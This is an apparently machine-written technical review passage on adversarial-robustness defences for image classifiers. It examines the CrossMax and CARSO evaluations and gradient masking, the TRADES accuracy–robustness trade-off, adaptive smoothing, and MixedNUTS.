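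Each round limited its changes to 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the perturbations added up. Fort measured a largest change of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. The default 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the corrected version includes a notice about it.

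The bug doesn't seem to affect the earlier steps, since each of those starts from the original image. The evidence that CrossMax masked gradients doesn't depend on the correction, because it comes from the difference between the direct and the transferred attack. The correction changed the final result from almost nothing to a small remainder.

Fort argues that a better version of the defence keeps more of its accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a model based on a quick public demonstration. Fort instead built a self-ensemble from 54 layers of ResNet152, attacked it within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the 14% left by Zhang and colleagues' attack, although the uncertainty in the smaller test covers much of the difference. It is also less than half of the 46.29% originally claimed for a self-ensemble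 on CIFAR-100, so the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Fort designed the defence, and a determined outside attacker might well lower the new figure.

Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two pictures after attacks at 8/255 had changed the model's label from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience picked the model's new labels. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not a mistake.

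Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar in a larger sample, where 28% of the attacked images that their network got wrong no longer clearly showed the labelled object. But two pictures from a lecture don't show how common such cases are for this defence. The defence had labelled 64 of every 100 CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the corrected attack broke about 50 of those 64. To bring the score back to 48%, people would have to agree with the model on about two-thirds of those 50. That is more than twice the 28% that Bartoldson and colleagues found, and their network was much more robust.

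### What remains untested

The highest scores, 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100, came from versions with light adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't release those models or the code to train them, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them. Adversarial training usually gives some real robustness, so the true figures for these versions are probably higher than 11% and 14%. But the original evaluation used the same attack on the same combining rule, so its scores for these versions are no more reliable than its other scores.

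Jabary (2025) partially checked the defence in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich. Jabary first rebuilt the defence from the paper's description and later switched to the released code. The thesis compares all eight combinations of three training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: random noise, shuffling the order of the resolutions, and light FGSM training. Using all three worked best, while shuffling alone made the network less robust.

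In the harder tests, which used FGSM, PGD and geometric patterns laid over the image, pooling the layers consistently did better than using the last layer alone. This supports pooling, but Jabary didn't attack a copy that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, and so couldn't rule out that CrossMax was hindering the gradient attacks. Jabary concludes that this design can't achieve "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training. Jabary also reports that the released model needs a graphics card with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, which offsets some of the saving from skipping adversarial training.

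*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) presents a later defence that runs several transformed copies of an image through a network and pools their hidden-layer features, rather than the predictions of separate heads. The paper also reports an adaptive attack with access to the gradients of every run. Under this attack, the defended network was still more robust than the competing methods were under attacks that did not take those methods into account. Generating the adversarial examples with 100 steps of PGD took eight times as long as without the defence, a delay that most attackers could accept.

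## CARSO: rebuilding the image from the classifier's activations

CARSO (Counter-Adversarial Recall of Synthetic Observations) builds its replacement images from hidden-layer activations alone, whereas MPD and FACM's conditional autoencoders build theirs from the altered pixels. A classifier processes the suspect image once, a generative model generates eight new images from the resulting activations, and the same classifier labels them. A rule then combines the eight sets of logits into one answer.

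Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi proposed CARSO in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and published the later version in a journal as *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They report a robust accuracy of 76.13% on CIFAR-10 and 66.65% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained networks they list. But when they replaced the combining rule with a plain mean, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.86%. The most likely explanation is that the rule hinders the attack much more than it helps the classifier.

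### From activations to new images

The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 that other researchers trained adversarially, and its weights stay frozen. CARSO collects activations from 26 places in it, covering most of the network's depth. A small convolutional network compresses each set of activations separately. A fully connected layer then compresses the results together into a code c of 512 numbers for CIFAR images and 768 for the larger TinyImageNet images.

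A conditional variational autoencoder turns this code into images. The encoder of an ordinary autoencoder gives each image one fixed code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the code z is a random draw from those bell curves. Training penalises curves that differ from the standard one, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two:

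D = ½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

For a single number, it is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.32 if μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The penalty makes it possible to discard the encoder after training, draw z from the standard curve and still get a plausible image from the decoder. A conditional VAE also gives both halves some side information, so that the decoder produces an image that fits it. In CARSO the side information is c, and training minimises

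E[ R(x, Decoder(z, c)) + D ]

Here x is the clean image and R is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. During training, the encoder receives c and the image, which may be an attacked version of x. After training, CARSO keeps only the decoder and the layers that compute c. For each new image, it draws z at random eight times to produce eight reconstructions, so all their image-specific information comes from c.

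The decoder never receives the input, so it can't copy the pixels along with the perturbation, which the pixel-trained U-net tended to do on ImageNet.

As a further reason for using the activations, Ballarin and colleagues speculate that a record of them at every stage describes the growth of a perturbation better than the image alone could. Like the conditions for FACM's autoencoders, the activations contain no information that isn't already in the image, but they may be easier for a small decoder to use.

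### Training on clean and attacked images

Ballarin and colleagues train the VAE, which they call the purifier, on batches that mix clean and attacked images. The attacked images are split evenly between FGSM and 40-step PGD, each at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They chose this mix after preliminary tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A purifier trained only on PGD examples did poorly on clean images and remained vulnerable to FGSM and to smaller perturbations. Using the full mix but limiting each batch to one kind of attack also lowered accuracy under attack.

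All these attacks target only the classifier, so the purifier learns to undo grey-box attacks and is not trained on perturbations aimed at the decoder. Liao and colleagues trained their U-net in a similar way, and white-box PGD later reduced its accuracy to zero.

The share of attacked images is 50% on CIFAR-10, 15% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on TinyImageNet. A TinyImageNet batch of 1,024 images therefore contains about ten attacked images, or two or three for each combination of attack and budget.

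### The reported gains

CARSO raises accuracy under attack on all three datasets at 8/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, classifier alone | 92.16% | 73.85% | 65.19% |
| Clean accuracy, CARSO | 86.86% | 68.06% | 56.32% |
| Accuracy under attack, classifier alone | 67.73% | 39.18% | 31.30% |
| Accuracy under attack, CARSO | 76.13% | 66.65% | 53.56% |
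| Share of correct labels lost to the attack, classifier alone | 27% | 47% | 52% |
| Share of correct labels lost to the attack, CARSO | 12% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows can be derived from the others. The classifier alone was tested against the standard version of AutoAttack, and CARSO was tested against the version for randomised defences.

The strangest result is on CIFAR-100, where CARSO's accuracy under attack is within 1.5 points of its clean accuracy. A white-box attacker with the usual budget could therefore change only about one correct label in fifty, whereas the classifier alone loses nearly half of its correct labels. The classifier alone also loses more on the two datasets with many classes than on CIFAR-10, as one would expect when there are more wrong classes close by, but CARSO loses the most on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

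Training on attacked images doesn't explain this pattern. The purifier is trained on the most attacked images for CIFAR-10, where CARSO loses the largest share of its correct labels, and on hardly any for TinyImageNet. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in other ways, but the resistance to attack must come largely from something else.

Ballarin and colleagues also tried CARSO with weaker classifiers. Accuracy under attack rose from 60.75% to 70.70% and from 62.80% to 73.35% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and from 32.06% to 55.80% for one CIFAR-100 classifier. The CIFAR-100 result was again within 1.5 points of the system's clean accuracy, which was 57.23%.

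Ballarin and colleagues attribute part of the lost clean accuracy to the VAE, which is not good at generating complex images. Diffusion models would produce better ones, but computing gradients through their many denoising steps is much harder. They chose a VAE because its decoder has exact gradients, which give the attacker the best possible chance. Weaker attacks can overstate a defence's robustness. The strongest diffusion-based purifier in their CIFAR-10 comparison scored 78.12% in its original evaluation, but only 66.41% under a 200-step PGD attack with EoT designed for such systems. CARSO scored 76.89% under the same kind of attack, slightly above its AutoAttack result.

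In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu prove that a gradient attack on a classifier protected by a diffusion-based purifier effectively targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the purified images are themselves adversarial. They attribute the apparent robustness of these purifiers to inaccurate gradients and poor evaluation methods. CARSO's exact gradients avoid the first problem, but its decoder gives an attacker a similar target.

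### Removing adversarial training

CARSO uses its classifier twice, once to supply the activations and once to label the reconstructions. In an ablation (an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system), Ballarin and colleagues used separate networks for the two jobs and tried ordinary training for each:

| Network that supplies activations | Network that labels reconstructions | CIFAR-10, clean → attacked | CIFAR-100, clean → attacked |
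|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% → 76.13% | 68.06% → 66.65% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% → 79.75% | 68.76% → 67.16% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% → 70.70% | 43.95% → 40.32% |

Clean accuracy was 67.43% on CIFAR-10 and 43.73% on CIFAR-100 when an adversarially trained network supplied the activations and an ordinary one labelled the reconstructions. The paper reports only that accuracy under attack was below the figures in the last row.

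The second row does better than the original design on both datasets. This is surprising because, within the same perturbation budget, an attacker can usually change an ordinary network's activations far more than those of an adversarially trained one. The decoder depends entirely on those activations, so a strong attack should have benefited from the change. On TinyImageNet, the original design did better under attack (53.56% versus 52.81%). Ballarin and colleagues keep the original design for that reason, and point out that all these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

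The last row is even stranger. PGD normally reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, yet a system made of two such networks and a purifier loses only 2.44 points to a white-box attack. The 70.70% in this row also appears in the paper as the score of CARSO with one of the weaker classifiers, so it could be a copying error. But the loss on CIFAR-100 is also small, at 3.63 points. Either the purifier makes ordinary networks very robust, although its training never includes an attack on the whole system, or the attack isn't working properly.

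### A sum of exponentials

The combining rule is the most unusual part of CARSO. If lᵢᵅ is the logit for class i on reconstruction α, the system computes

Pᵢ = (1/Z) · Π over α of exp(exp(lᵢᵅ))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, so this equals

Pᵢ = (1/Z) · exp(Sᵢ), with Sᵢ = Σ over α of exp(lᵢᵅ)

CARSO exponentiates every logit, adds the results for each class over the eight reconstructions, and picks the class with the largest sum.

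Ballarin and colleagues wanted a rule that an attacker couldn't overturn by targeting only a few reconstructions, whether by lowering the right class's logit or raising a wrong one's. If the logits were averaged, a single very low one could drag down the right class. Their rule prevents this by summing exp(l), which is always positive, so at worst a reconstruction adds almost nothing to the sum. They concede that an attacker can raise a wrong logit without limit, but argue that dividing by the very large Z counteracts this.

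The first half of the argument is correct, but the second isn't. Z is the same for every class, so dividing by it never changes which class comes first. And because the exponential grows so quickly, one confident reconstruction can outweigh the other seven. The table shows this with invented logits for an attacked picture of a cat. Each cell gives the score for "cat", then the score for "truck":

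| Eight reconstructions | Mean logit | CARSO's sum S | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 6, truck 3 in all | **6.00**, 3.00 | **3,227**, 161 | **0.95**, 0.05 |
| The same, but cat −20 in one | 2.75, **3.00** | **2,824**, 161 | **0.83**, 0.17 |
| The same, but cat 3 and truck 8 in one | **5.63**, 3.63 | 2,844, **3,122** | **0.83**, 0.17 |
| Cat 3, truck 6 in all | 3.00, **6.00** | 161, **3,227** | 0.05, **0.95** |

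CARSO's rule corrects the mean's mistake in the second row but gets the third row wrong, even though seven of the eight reconstructions there still clearly show a cat. The mean's mistake requires an extreme logit of −20, whereas a logit of 8 is enough to cause CARSO's. Averaging the probabilities gets both rows right because no reconstruction can contribute more than 1/8 to a class's average. Ballarin and colleagues object to this method because an attacker can change a probability through either the class's own logit or the others, but the limit of 1/8 applies in both cases.

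So the rule should make some attacks easier, since one reconstruction that looks very much like a truck can be enough. It also makes the attacker's gradient much less useful. In the first row, the two sums differ by about 3,067, so after the final exponential and division by Z, the probability of "truck" is about 10⁻¹³³². The 32-bit numbers that neural networks usually run on can't represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this to zero. The probability of "cat" is then exactly 1, and the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are both exactly 0.

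The loss stays flat even when the attack has made a lot of progress. If a perturbation lowers the logit for "cat" from 6 to 4 in every reconstruction, with "truck" still at 3, the sums differ by about 276, so the probability of "truck" still rounds to zero. A softmax over the mean logits would give "cat" only 73%, so an attacker could use it to track progress that doesn't show up under CARSO's rule.

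AutoAttack also uses a second loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the leading class's advantage by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The overall scale of the scores therefore doesn't affect this loss. It still has a usable gradient if the attack receives S or the logarithm of P, but it is also flat if the attack receives the rounded probabilities.

Even if the gradient were usable, it would come mostly from the reconstruction with the highest logit. If one reconstruction gives "cat" a logit of 7 and the other seven give it 4, the first accounts for about 74% of the sum and of its gradient. The attack would then mostly target that reconstruction, but CARSO draws eight new ones at the next step.

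### The same network with a mean

In another ablation, Ballarin and colleagues changed only the combining rule, from the double exponential to a mean of the logits. Clean accuracy did not change, but accuracy under attack collapsed:

| Combining rule | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-100 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 76.13% | 66.65% |
| Mean of the logits | 0.86% | 4.36% |

They present this as support for the rule, and write that a thorough investigation is needed to explain why the rule improves the defence so much.

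The results for the mean show that the classifier's adversarial training offers almost no protection in CARSO. The classifier alone keeps 67.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding the purifier and averaging makes the system far less robust. Adversarial training protects a network against small changes to its own input. In CARSO, that input comes from the decoder, and a change of 8/255 to the original image can apparently make the decoder produce an image that the classifier processes quite differently.

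The double exponential would then have to provide nearly all of the robustness by itself. This would require that most attacks that fool the mean leave one or two reconstructions classified correctly with high confidence, and that no other attack within the budget can cause one to be misclassified with high confidence. That is possible, but nothing in the training encourages it. The two rules also seem to agree on nearly all clean images, since clean accuracy is the same with both. If the eight reconstructions usually resemble each other, the rule should also make little difference under attack, as in the last row of the table of logits.

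Gradient masking is a simpler explanation. The perturbations that fool the system exist in both versions, and the attack finds them when the loss has a useful gradient. By the standard that Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied to CrossMax, a drop from 76% to 1% is strong evidence of masking in CARSO.

Running the adversarial images made for the mean version through the original CARSO would largely settle the question. Zhang and colleagues tested CrossMax this way. If CARSO labelled most of these images correctly, the rule would be adding real robustness, at least against this attack. If accuracy fell to, say, 20%, CARSO's robust accuracy could be no higher than that, and the classifier alone would be the better defence. Ballarin and colleagues report no such test, and nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of CARSO.

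### What the safeguards can detect

As precautions, Ballarin and colleagues attacked the complete system with exact gradients and used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. At each of its 100 steps, this attack averages gradients over 20 runs of CARSO, or 160 reconstructions. AutoAttack's built-in checks showed no problems, and the separate PGD attack with EoT gave almost the same accuracy.

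These precautions deal with the randomness of z more than with the combining rule. EoT averages out differences between runs, but the average of 20 gradients that have all rounded to zero is still zero. The separate PGD attack uses the cross-entropy loss, so it would get stuck on the same zero gradients, and its agreement with AutoAttack adds little evidence. The randomised version of AutoAttack also leaves out Square, and Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble showed that even adding it may not be enough.

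The last safeguard against gradient masking is a test with an attack budget of 0.95, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. If an attack this large fails, that is a common sign of gradient masking. The attack reduced CARSO's accuracy to below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and about zero on TinyImageNet, all below random guessing.

But this test is easy to pass. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, which reduces accuracy to about chance. At 0.95, the attacker can replace almost the whole picture, and even a poor gradient will often lead to an image the classifier mislabels. The result shows that the system's gradients are not useless everywhere, but it is weak evidence that the attack can find the much smaller set of adversarial examples within 8/255, a budget about thirty times smaller.

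A better test would keep the budget at 8/255 and change the loss. An attacker could ignore the final probabilities and lower the margin between the right class and the strongest wrong one, averaged over all the reconstructions. This loss doesn't go flat when the system is confident, and it weights every reconstruction equally.

An attack on the code c might be simpler still. CARSO's randomness enters only through z, after the network has computed c, so c is always the same for a given image. The attacker could choose a training picture of a truck, x₂, and minimise

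‖c(x + δ) − c(x₂)‖²

over the perturbations δ within the budget. If the two codes became close enough, the decoder would draw trucks whatever the value of z, and the combining rule would make no difference. The attack needs neither EoT nor gradients through the decoder. Like Papernot and McDaniel's guide image, it aims for a stricter match than necessary, so a failure would prove little. A success would show directly that the 512 numbers no longer describe the original picture.

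Because Ballarin and colleagues have released their trained models, outside researchers could run all of these tests. They could also fix the eight values of z once and use them for every image. This would make CARSO deterministic, so they could test it with the standard version of AutoAttack, including Square. Each prediction would still require nine runs of the classifier, one for the activations and eight for the reconstructions.

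## Adaptive smoothing: weighing clean accuracy against robustness

CARSO lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and REGroup lowers it by 10 on ImageNet. If attacks are rare, such a defence may cause more mistakes than it prevents. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) try to reduce this loss by mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one. A small network uses hidden-layer activations from both to set the weight of each. How well this can work depends partly on why making a classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy, which researchers still dispute.

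### The TRADES objective

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it. FACM's TRADES classifier correctly classified 80.98% of clean images and 47.2% under AutoAttack, so its natural error was about 19% and its boundary error was at least about 34%.

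The TRADES training method has one term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second compares the prediction for a clean image with the prediction for its attacked version, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. It doesn't use the true label. The parameter β sets the weight of the second term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at about 8/255:

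| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under attack and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, raising β across the whole range reduced clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

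For some data, the trade-off is unavoidable. In an example by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker who can move the number by ε can always reach a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack.

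### An example in which the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example closer to how image classifiers work. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred very slightly on the label's side of zero.

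Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, centred at 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature, which is at +1 or −1, by only 0.06.

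Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The limit arises because the attack makes inputs from the two classes look the same. Without an attack, an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average about −0.03 most likely belongs to class −1, as one of the 5% of that class with a wrong strong feature. Under attack, it could also belong to class +1, because 95% of that class looks like this once the attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier must give the same label in both situations. If it chooses −1, it gets the 5% right but misclassifies the 95% under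 attack, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data themselves. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

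*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that some perturbations in this example don't produce proper adversarial examples. If an input of class +1 already has a strong feature of −1 and the attacker shifts the weak features too, all the evidence favours −1, and a classifier that answers −1 is arguably right. Fort raised a similar objection about photographs that people also labelled differently after an attack.

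### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (a different Yang from FACM's), argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. It was 0.737 on MNIST, where the budget is 0.1, and 0.094 on SVHN, where the budget is 0.031, after they removed three faulty examples from SVHN.

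They then prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label never changes. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others.

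But this perfect classifier needs every possible image of each class, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone can train it. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, which labels only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to Bai, Anderson and colleagues.

The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the example by Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is more than 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, yet accuracy and robustness still conflict in this example. With so many features, random samples are nearly always far apart in ℓ∞, even when the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the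 whole distribution of images.

Their training experiments are more convincing. A TRADES network with β = 6 correctly classified 98.93% of clean CIFAR-10 training images and 91.23% of attacked ones, but on test images these figures fell to 84.46% and 48.58%. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on images it had learned from, but was less so on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training to improve performance on new images, raised the test figures to 84.69% and 52.32%. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46% and accuracy under attack from 58.12% to 63.24%.

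At least part of the drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from poor generalisation, which more data can reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, trained on far more images, is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, also find that robustness can, in theory, require only a small loss of clean accuracy. For two classes and no limit on the classifier's complexity, they prove that the robust classifier differs from the most accurate possible one by a distance of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate one is. This limits how far the decision boundary moves, but clean accuracy also depends on how many images lie in the area it crosses.

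### Mixing two classifiers

Adaptive smoothing starts from two trained networks, an accurate one (g) and a robust one (h). If gᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x) are the probabilities they give to class i, the mixture's logit for that class is

log( (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x) )

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α gives the robust network more influence. The logarithm turns the probabilities back into logits, because standard attacks are designed for logits and attacking the probabilities directly could mask the gradients. It doesn't change which class scores highest.

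We can work out when the accurate network is unable to change the robust network's answer. Let y be the class that h favours and i any other class. The mixture prefers y to i if

(1 − α) · (g_y − gᵢ) + α · (h_y − hᵢ) > 0

The probabilities in g lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − gᵢ can't be lower than −1. Even in that worst case, y still wins if

h_y − hᵢ > (1 − α) / α

With α = 0.7, the required margin is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the robust network's margin stays above 0.43 for every perturbation within the budget, none of those perturbations can change the mixture's answer. With α = 0.5, the margin would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the guarantee can hold only if the robust network has more than half the weight.

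Here are three invented cases with α = 0.7, all for a picture of a cat:

| Image | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, robust network confident | Truck 1.00 | Cat 0.80, truck 0.10 | **Cat 0.56**, truck 0.37 |
| Attacked, robust network unsure | Truck 1.00 | Cat 0.60, truck 0.30 | Cat 0.42, **truck 0.51** |
| Clean, robust network wrong | Cat 1.00 | Dog 0.50, cat 0.40 | **Cat 0.58**, dog 0.35 |

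If the mixture averaged logits instead, that guarantee would not hold, because one huge logit from the accurate network could outweigh any logit from the robust network.

The guarantee preserves the robust network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It also requires knowing the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce. For most networks, researchers can only estimate that margin with an attack, but for some they can prove that no class probability changes by more than K per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size at most ε then lowers the margin by at most 2Kε, so the guarantee holds if the margin on the unaltered image exceeds (1 − α)/α + 2Kε.

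Mixing helps because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On CIFAR-10, Bai, Anderson and colleagues found that a robust network's margin averaged 0.774, with a median of 0.933, on images it classified correctly under AutoAttack. On clean images it misclassified, the average was 0.434 and the median 0.378. With α = 0.7, an accurate network therefore cannot overturn most of the robust network's correct answers under attack, but when it is confident it can correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images.

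Even a fixed mixing weight α improves the trade-off. Mixing two TRADES networks, one with β = 0 and one with β = 6, gave about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had reported 84.92% and 56.61% for the β = 6 network alone. Unlike changing β, changing α doesn't require training a new network.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues also ran the kind of transfer test that exposed CrossMax. They computed perturbations on each network separately and applied them to the mixture. When α was above 0.55, these perturbations did less damage than attacking the mixture directly, so they found no sign that mixing had masked the gradients.

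### The mixing network and how to attack it

The best weight differs from image to image, so adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with α(x). A small network based on ResNet-18 computes α(x) from hidden-layer activations taken at two depths in both classifiers. The value should be low on clean images, to favor the accurate network, and high when an attack has targeted that network, to favor the robust one. It should also be low when an attack has targeted only the robust network, because such perturbations rarely fool the accurate one.

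Bai, Anderson and colleagues prove that some α(x) makes the mixture correct whenever either network is correct. Their proof sets α to 0 where the accurate network is correct and to 1 elsewhere. This choice requires the true label, so the proof doesn't show that a network can learn the rule.

Adaptive smoothing freezes both classifiers and trains only the mixing network. The mixture's cross-entropy isn't enough as a loss, because the robust classifier has already learned the training images. In one case its accuracy under PGD was 93.01% on training images and 45.55% on test images, so training would include few examples of its failures. A second loss is therefore added, which uses the better classifier for each kind of image as the target for α.

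The mixing network also gives attackers a new target. A perturbation that lowers α(x) shifts weight to the accurate network, which has almost no robustness. The mixing network is adapted from a detector that Carlini and Wagner had defeated by attacking it together with the classifier. To prepare for this, Bai, Anderson and colleagues train it on attacks that also try to lower α. Here are their CIFAR-100 results with three sets of training attacks. The grey-box attacker uses the gradients of both classifiers but not those of the mixing network:

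| Attacks used in training | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with a term that lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack's PGD attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |
| Robust network alone | 69.17% | – | 40.86% | 36.98% | – |

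The first row shows how much a grey-box test can overstate robustness. In that test, the system appears almost as robust as the robust network, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by another 16.5 points. Training on stronger attacks recovers more than half of that loss but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points.

The extra term in the last column changes the results by less than 0.3 points, and accuracy in the first row is slightly higher with it. Perhaps AutoAttack already makes good use of the mixing network's gradient, or perhaps a better-designed term would do more damage. Keeping α(x) at or above a fixed value such as 0.7 limits the risk. With a minimum of 0.7, the guarantee holds for every image on which the robust network's margin stays above 0.43, whatever the attacker does to the mixing network. But the accurate network can then correct fewer mistakes on clean images.

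With stronger classifiers, adaptive smoothing gains clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and loses some robustness. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate network | 98.50% → not reported | 91.38% → 0.00% |
| Robust network | 93.25% → 70.69% | 75.22% → 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% → 68.06% | 85.21% → 38.72% |

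The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, where the robust network has more clean mistakes to correct. Some of the gain comes from extra data, because the accurate network was pre-trained on a very large collection of ImageNet photographs. One of the method's main advantages is that it can make good use of such pre-trained networks, which adversarial training can't always do.

These scores are more trustworthy than those of FACM or CARSO because the mixture is deterministic and AutoAttack's Square component found few adversarial examples that its gradient attacks had missed. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench has verified the results. The documentation also lists a second CIFAR-100 model with 80.18% clean accuracy and 35.15% accuracy under AutoAttack.

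### MixedNUTS: mixing without hidden layers

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the mixing network, returns to a fixed α, and instead changes how confident the two classifiers are. It assigns a probability of 1 to the accurate network's most probable class and 0 to every other class. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged and stops it from being more confident when an attack has caused an error than when it is right.

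For the robust network, they try to widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. They rescale its logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, add a constant c, and use a function called GELU to push negative values towards zero. If u is the result, the new logit is

s · |u|ᵖ · sign(u)

With p = 3 and s = 0.25, values of 2 and 1 become 2 and 0.25, so the lead grows from 1 to 1.75. Values of 1.1 and 1 become about 0.33 and 0.25, so the lead shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.08. Clear leads grow and narrow ones shrink, but the order of the classes almost always stays the same.

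To choose c, p and s, Bai, Zhou and colleagues try 512 combinations. For each one, they find the margin that 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack exceed, and set α so that this margin equals (1 − α)/α. They then count the robust network's mistakes on clean images that exceed the same margin, because the accurate network can't correct those. They keep the combination with the fewest such mistakes. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images to measure the margins takes about an hour on a graphics card.

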